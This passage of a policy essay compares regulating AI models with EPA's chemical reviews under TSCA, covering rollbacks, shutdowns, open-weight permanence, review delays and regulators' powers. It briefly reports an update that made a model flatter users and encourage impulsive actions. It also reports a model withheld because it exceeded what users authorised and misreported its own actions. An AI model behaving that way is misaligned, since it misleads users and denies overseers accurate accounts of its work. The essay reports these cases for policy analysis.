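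Developers can also remove tools. In July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because users could make it display the full text of pages in ways the company had not intended. This left the model's own abilities unchanged, and browsing returned some months later. Removing a tool is a good response when the danger comes from what a model can access, but customers who run agent software can often attach a similar tool themselves.

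User verification limits a capability to people the developer has checked. Microsoft added it to a product already in use in June 2022, when it tightened access to its facial recognition service. New customers had to apply and explain their purpose immediately, while existing customers had a year to do so. A one-year grace period is sensible for an airport that checks passengers' faces, but it would be far too long for a hacking capability, which the developer would have to block before verifying users.

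If an update causes a problem, the developer can restore the previous version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them excessively, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Test results before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, so the company did not identify the problem before users did.

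The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault. A rollback would do less about a skill the model already had before the update. Both versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack, so restoring the earlier one would at best have reduced the danger. To remove such a skill, a developer may have to go back a whole generation. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so moving customers back to it from GPT-6 Astra would have removed that ability, but customers would also have lost the newer model's other improvements.

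A complete shutdown is the surest measure and the most disruptive. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, all customers lost access, including those who had never asked about security. People also become attached to a model or build their work around it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Although that removal had nothing to do with danger, a regulator that shut down a popular model would face at least as much pressure.

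### Models held back from the start

Companies have withheld several models in 2026, but withholding a model is a different decision from withdrawing one after release. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations from the beginning. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. That month OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately report what it had done. In November Anthropic announced that it was delaying a model's public release, and CyberScoop reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of the model.

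A developer that holds a model back loses income and prestige, but takes nothing away from existing customers. Holding a model back is more like an EPA order that makes a company wait to sell a new chemical than like a section 6 ban, where EPA has to justify ending a business. These cases show that developers will sometimes delay a launch, but they are weak evidence that a developer would withdraw a profitable model that millions of people already use.

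They also leave the decision with the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but called for independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. A developer can withhold a model without disclosing its evidence of that risk, but a regulator would have to defend its evidence for a suspension in court.

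### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model already on the market comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding instead of issuing a request.

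The article sets a more specific test for the milder measure than for the severe ones. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated cause for concern. Under the article, a request for restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a developer would probably argue, as the asbestos companies did, that a milder measure would have worked. The Commission would be safer if it evaluated the model first whenever there is time. The article has no counterpart to EPA's emergency suspension, which has its own test and an expiry date.

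The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet. It could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent requests for information that month, but these are a much earlier step in the process.

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall would have much the same effect, because closing access stops everyone from using it. For an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer stop offering the download, but a recall would depend on whether the people who downloaded it, who may be anonymous, chose to delete their copies.

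### Why open weights cannot come back

Copies of an open-weight model are like stocks of a chemical that nobody can collect, but they are worse because any remaining copy can supply everybody again and never runs out. If growers had returned 99% of their DCPA, exposure would have fallen by about 99%, and the rest would eventually have run out. Suppose a thousand people have downloaded a model, and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. On average, ten copies will survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000.

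In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did not get the model back. A leak can turn a restricted model into an open one, so a developer that relies on being able to withdraw a hosted model also has to protect the weights from theft.

Action against hosting sites can still reduce access. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an internet forum known for hateful content, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Removal stops casual users who would have found the model through a search, though anyone who knows where else to look can still get it with little trouble.

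Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, which need many expensive chips. A law could require them to stop selling access to a listed model and to close the accounts of customers who use it for attacks. They could recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. But changing a few parameters changes the fingerprint, and a cloud company cannot easily see what a customer runs on rented machines without inspecting private data. People with enough chips of their own don't need a cloud company, and smaller models can run on a laptop. These measures can still make misuse slower and more expensive, which gives defenders some time to repair their systems.

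Developers might one day build safeguards that resist removal into model weights. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes work on model safeguards as largely a cycle of new defences followed by new attacks. A developer should not count on such a safeguard to last for as long as people keep the weights.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

The permanence that makes open weights dangerous is also their main attraction. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly be the user's property, because a company can change or restrict a hosted one at will. The June 2026 shutdown supports this argument. A hospital running an open model on its own computers would still have had its model that day, and it need not send patient records to an AI company. Researchers can also examine the weights directly and repeat each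 other's experiments on a model that will not change.

Open models create competition and protect people when a government or developer withdraws a model for bad reasons. The essay accepts that nobody can keep criminals from using them. This drawback is small for most models, since a model that writes mediocre essays is of little use to a criminal. One more release also adds little danger if equally capable models are already public, although developers who all reason this way can together raise the overall danger.

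*Can open-weight models ever be safe* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) describes each new open-weight model as an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

That description is too strong for a weak model but fair for one near the frontier, because nobody can end the experiment if it goes badly. They call for widely accepted standards for when openness is justified and when restraint is necessary.

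Such a standard would have to be stricter for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights. A regulator can accept some uncertainty about a hosted model and rely on filters, retests and suspension. The pre-release test for open weights has to allow for what people may do with the model over several years. The developer should try hostile fine-tuning, use the best available agent software, and leave a margin below the danger level for methods that do not exist yet. A model that only just passes would be acceptable as a hosted product but a poor candidate for open release.

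A developer could also host a model first and publish its weights later. Suppose outsiders would find a serious danger in 5 of every 100 such models within two years, including 3 in the first six months. A six-month wait would then keep three dangerous models from becoming permanently available, but it would also delay the 95 in which nobody finds anything. The wait would achieve less if outsiders could only send requests to the hosted model, since many dangers appear only when someone fine-tunes it. The developer would therefore need to let some independent researchers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers during the wait, with the safeguards off.

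## How fast regulators act

Congress put deadlines on EPA's main TSCA powers in 2016, partly because the agency had been slow to use them. EPA now has 90 days to decide on a notice about a new chemical or a new use. If it finds that a chemical already in commerce presents an unreasonable risk, it has one year to propose a restriction and two years to issue the final rule, with extensions of up to two years in total. EPA seldom meets the 90-day deadline and is several years late with some restrictions. A regulator this slow would often still be reviewing an AI model when its developer replaced it.

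### Reviews that rarely take 90 days

EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its premanufacture reviews within 90 days between 2017 and May 2022, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Depending on the year, 53% to 90% took more than 180 days.

EPA was no faster with new-use notices. GAO's yearly percentages imply that EPA decided 29 of them between June 2016 and May 2022, one within 90 days and 19 after more than 180 days. It allowed all 29 uses, 22 of them with restrictions, though this count excludes withdrawn notices. Companies that avoid filing may therefore fear the wait more than a refusal.

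EPA can meet the deadline when a case is simple. It decided about four-fifths of 159 notices on genetically modified microorganisms on time, and it cleared all but one of those microorganisms without restrictions, so it rarely had to negotiate an order. A notice about a dangerous AI capability is unlikely to be that simple.

EPA disputes that it missed the 90-day deadlines, because in almost every late case the company had agreed to suspend the clock. A company may find this hard to refuse if EPA would otherwise decide on incomplete evidence. EPA also has a formal power to extend a review, but it must publish its reasons, and courts can examine them. GAO found that EPA had used that power only once since 2016, after a government shutdown.

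On 1 June 2026 EPA had 571 submissions pending, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond. EPA had also reported 571 for 1 January 2025, so the backlog had not shrunk in 17 months. These totals include exemption applications and cases that are not yet late. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) leaves out the exemptions and counts 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May. Of these, 416 had passed 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. Companies cause some of the delay themselves. In April 2025, 136 of 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to give EPA information or sign an order.

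Prero, Culleen and colleagues (2025), in *Pesticides and Chemicals*, report that EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before. At that rate, EPA would need more than three years to finish the 453 chemicals, even if nobody filed another notice. The 18 premanufacture notices that EPA both received and decided that year took less than six months on average. The lawyers see promise in this, but the average was bound to be low because it excludes any notice that took longer than twelve months.

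EPA has also been slow to process reports of newly found dangers. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of about 3,000 notices under section 8(e), according to AIHA's *EPA Addresses Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications* (2025). At the usual rate of filing, that may have been more than five years' worth. Staff sent over 900 of the notices to other parts of the agency, which presumably could have used them earlier.

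### Restrictions that arrive years late

Three chemicals that EPA evaluated in 2020 and early 2021 still had no final rules in the autumn of 2026, and a fourth had no proposed rule. The dates come from EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, a status page last updated on 22 October.

| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Final rule due | Position on 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
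| 1-Bromopropane, a solvent | August 2020 | August 2022 | Proposed in July 2024 |
| N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent | December 2020 | December 2022 | Proposed in June 2024 |
| Pigment Violet 29 | January 2021 | January 2023 | Proposed in December 2024 |
| HBCD, a flame retardant | September 2020 | September 2022 | Nothing proposed |

The government's 2026 agenda had predicted the three final rules for July and August and the HBCD proposal for September.

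Policy changes took up some of the time. In 2021, under a new administration, EPA reopened its first ten evaluations, partly because it had assumed in them that workers always wear protective equipment. In September 2025, under the next administration, EPA proposed to take such equipment into account again.

A court can overturn even a finished rule. Of the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated, methylene chloride, another solvent, was the only one it finished evaluating on time, in June 2020. EPA restricted it in 2024, but on 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk. The court found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Almost ten years after it began the evaluation, EPA must now reconsider whether the solvent poses an unreasonable risk. The case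 shows that a quick decision saves no time if it fails in court, though one case cannot show that the deadline made the evaluation worse.

The court ruled more than two years after EPA issued the rule. An AI restriction would probably be obsolete by then, so a developer that won its case would gain little, and officials would have less reason to worry about losing. If regulators can restrict AI quickly, appeals therefore need to be decided in weeks.

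Companies may also get more time after a rule is final. Borst (2026) reported in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* that in July 2026 EPA delayed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals so that companies could install air monitoring and safety devices.

### Staff, money and fees

Before 2016, EPA made a formal decision on only about 20% of new-chemical submissions and let the rest go to market. Since then it has had to decide on all of them, which means roughly five times as many decisions, while its funding stayed almost level for six years. In fiscal year 2022, its toxics office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated it needed 374. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health specialists.

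GAO partly blamed management. EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff, and by 2022 it had hired no one under a special authority from Congress to fill up to 25 posts. EPA agreed to plan better but said that GAO had overstated the point and that the main cause was too little money. EPA seems to be right about the main cause, since no staffing plan could have absorbed a fivefold increase in decisions on a flat budget. But GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division was still not following most of 13 basic management practices. Its draft strategy set five goals without identifying the resources each would need, which is unlikely to have helped EPA argue for more resources.

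EPA may charge fees to cover up to a quarter of its costs of running TSCA, but the first fee rule after 2016 brought in only about 13% of a cost estimate that EPA called artificially low. EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, report that a stopgap law signed on 2 September extended it only to 11 December, and that Congress postponed its planned changes to TSCA as the midterm elections approached.

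EPA's lateness also delays its fee income. Manufacturers owe a $4.3 million fee for each risk evaluation, with the first half due 180 days after EPA publishes the evaluation's final scope. EPA chose five chemicals for evaluation in December 2024 and by late October 2026 had not published a final scope for any of them, so about $10.7 million in first payments was not yet due. In its 2027 budget request, EPA proposed cutting the equivalent of 61 full-time TSCA staff.

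### Too slow or too lenient?

Industry complains mainly about the wait. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 had experienced delays. Eleven said EPA's process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it favoured older chemicals over new ones. The last complaint is partly about safety, because companies design some new chemicals to replace more dangerous ones. GAO's sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check the manufacturers' financial claims.

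Environmental groups object more to what EPA approves than to how long it takes. One told GAO that the reviews should not be judged by their speed, and would go faster if companies sent complete information at the start. In January 2025, several environmental and labour groups sued over EPA's new procedures, which they say still let some persistent chemicals through on a fast track. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) describes another suit, from August 2026, over two chemicals used to make semiconductors.

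Both sides could be right, because a notice can sit in a queue for a year and still get a superficial review. EPA often has to redo its assessment, sometimes more than once, when a company sends information late. This adds months without necessarily making the decision stricter.

### How a review uses up a model's lead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about eight weeks after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of November. A 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra starting on its release date would have ended on 2 December, when customers could already use GPT-6.2 Astra.

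Open-weight models set a second limit on how long regulators can take to act. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the hosted one achieves much less, though people without powerful chips may still depend on hosted services. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

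Suppose a new hosted model has a dangerous hacking skill, and an open-weight model catches up after 198 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If customers keep full access during the review, the restriction is useful only for the days that remain when the review ends:

| Length of review | Someone finds the skill on release day | Someone finds it 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 168 days | 108 days |
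| 90 days | 108 days | 48 days |
| 180 days | 18 days | None |
| One year | None | None |

With Raschka's overall gap of three months, even a review that began on release day would end about when an equally capable open model appeared. These gaps are averages over many tests, so open-weight developers may take more or less time to match a particular skill. A regulator could extend the useful period by restricting open-weight releases, but an American or European regulator would struggle to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights.

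A 90-day review would still allow a good deal of testing. At GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, 29 runs would take 51 days in sequence, or about two days if run simultaneously on 29 copies of the network. The regulator could repeat the test with new agent software and give the developer time to respond. But a network like Zero Energy takes about five months to build, so the regulator would need to have difficult tests ready before anyone filed a notice.

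If an AI regulator took as long as EPA, its evidence of what leading models can do would be out of date by the time it acted. At the growth rate AISI measured, the hacking tasks that leading models can complete would be 2.4 times as long after 180 days and almost six times as long after a year.

### What the AI authorities can do now

Three public bodies do much of the work that an AI version of EPA's review would require. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

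| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, with duties across the whole AI Act | Can demand documents, and access for an evaluation | Yes, through the European Commission |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | By agreement with developers | None |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | By agreement with developers | None |

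These bodies are small compared with EPA's toxics office, but they would have far fewer products to review. EPA receives about 500 new-chemical submissions a year, whereas only a few dozen AI models might need close attention. The number of specialists matters more than total staff. Two health assessors could not keep up with hundreds of chemicals, and an AI regulator could fall behind in the same way if only two of its staff could tell whether a model had failed a test because it lacked the skill or because testers had elicited it poorly. The regulator would have to compete for those people with AI companies, which pay much more than governments.

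AISI has shown that a public body can work quickly. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November and published its results 18 days later, but it depends on developers for access. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but has barely begun to use them.

The June export controls on Fable 5 were the quickest official restriction, coming three days after its release. No chemical regulator described here has restricted a new product so soon, but the officials who imposed the controls had no published standard to apply.

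### Ways to gain time

Limits that apply while the review runs would help most. If the developer in the example restricted the hacking skill to vetted customers on the day someone found it, the limit could be useful for up to 198 days, however long the review took. But officials have less reason to hurry when customers are the ones waiting, which may partly explain why 307 chemical notices could sit for more than a year. An interim limit should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes evidence for keeping it, much as EPA's emergency suspensions lapse if the agency does not move to cancel the pesticide.

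Accredited outsiders could run many of the tests. EPA already pays contractors to draft hazard and exposure reports on new chemicals, but the contractors cannot write rules or set policy. Using outsiders to test AI would likewise shorten the testing more than the regulator's decision. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The regulator should choose the tester and charge the developer, because a tester that depends on the developer for its next contract has an incentive not to report problems.

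Automated tests take little effort to repeat, so a regulator could run a standard set on every major update within days. EPA has tried something similar for new biofuels by combining six risk assessments into one report. A standard set is best at showing that a familiar danger has grown. It would miss a skill that nobody had thought to test for, and developers may train on the tests if the regulator does not replace them often.

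Fees could pay for the specialists. A hundred specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $30 million a year, or $3 million from each of the ten largest developers. Each developer would pay less than the fee manufacturers share for one TSCA risk evaluation. The charge should be annual, because a large fee for each notice would give developers another reason not to look for dangers. Congress should also make the authority to charge it permanent, so that the regulator does not have to plan its staffing around stopgap laws.

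A deadline also needs a default outcome that neither the regulator nor the company can quietly avoid. TSCA's old default let a company go ahead once EPA's time ran out. This kept products from being held up but left most without a formal decision. The current default is easy to avoid because EPA and the company can agree to suspend the clock. An AI law should ban such suspensions. If the regulator had not decided after one extension, the interim limits would end, unless the developer had failed to hand over its test results.
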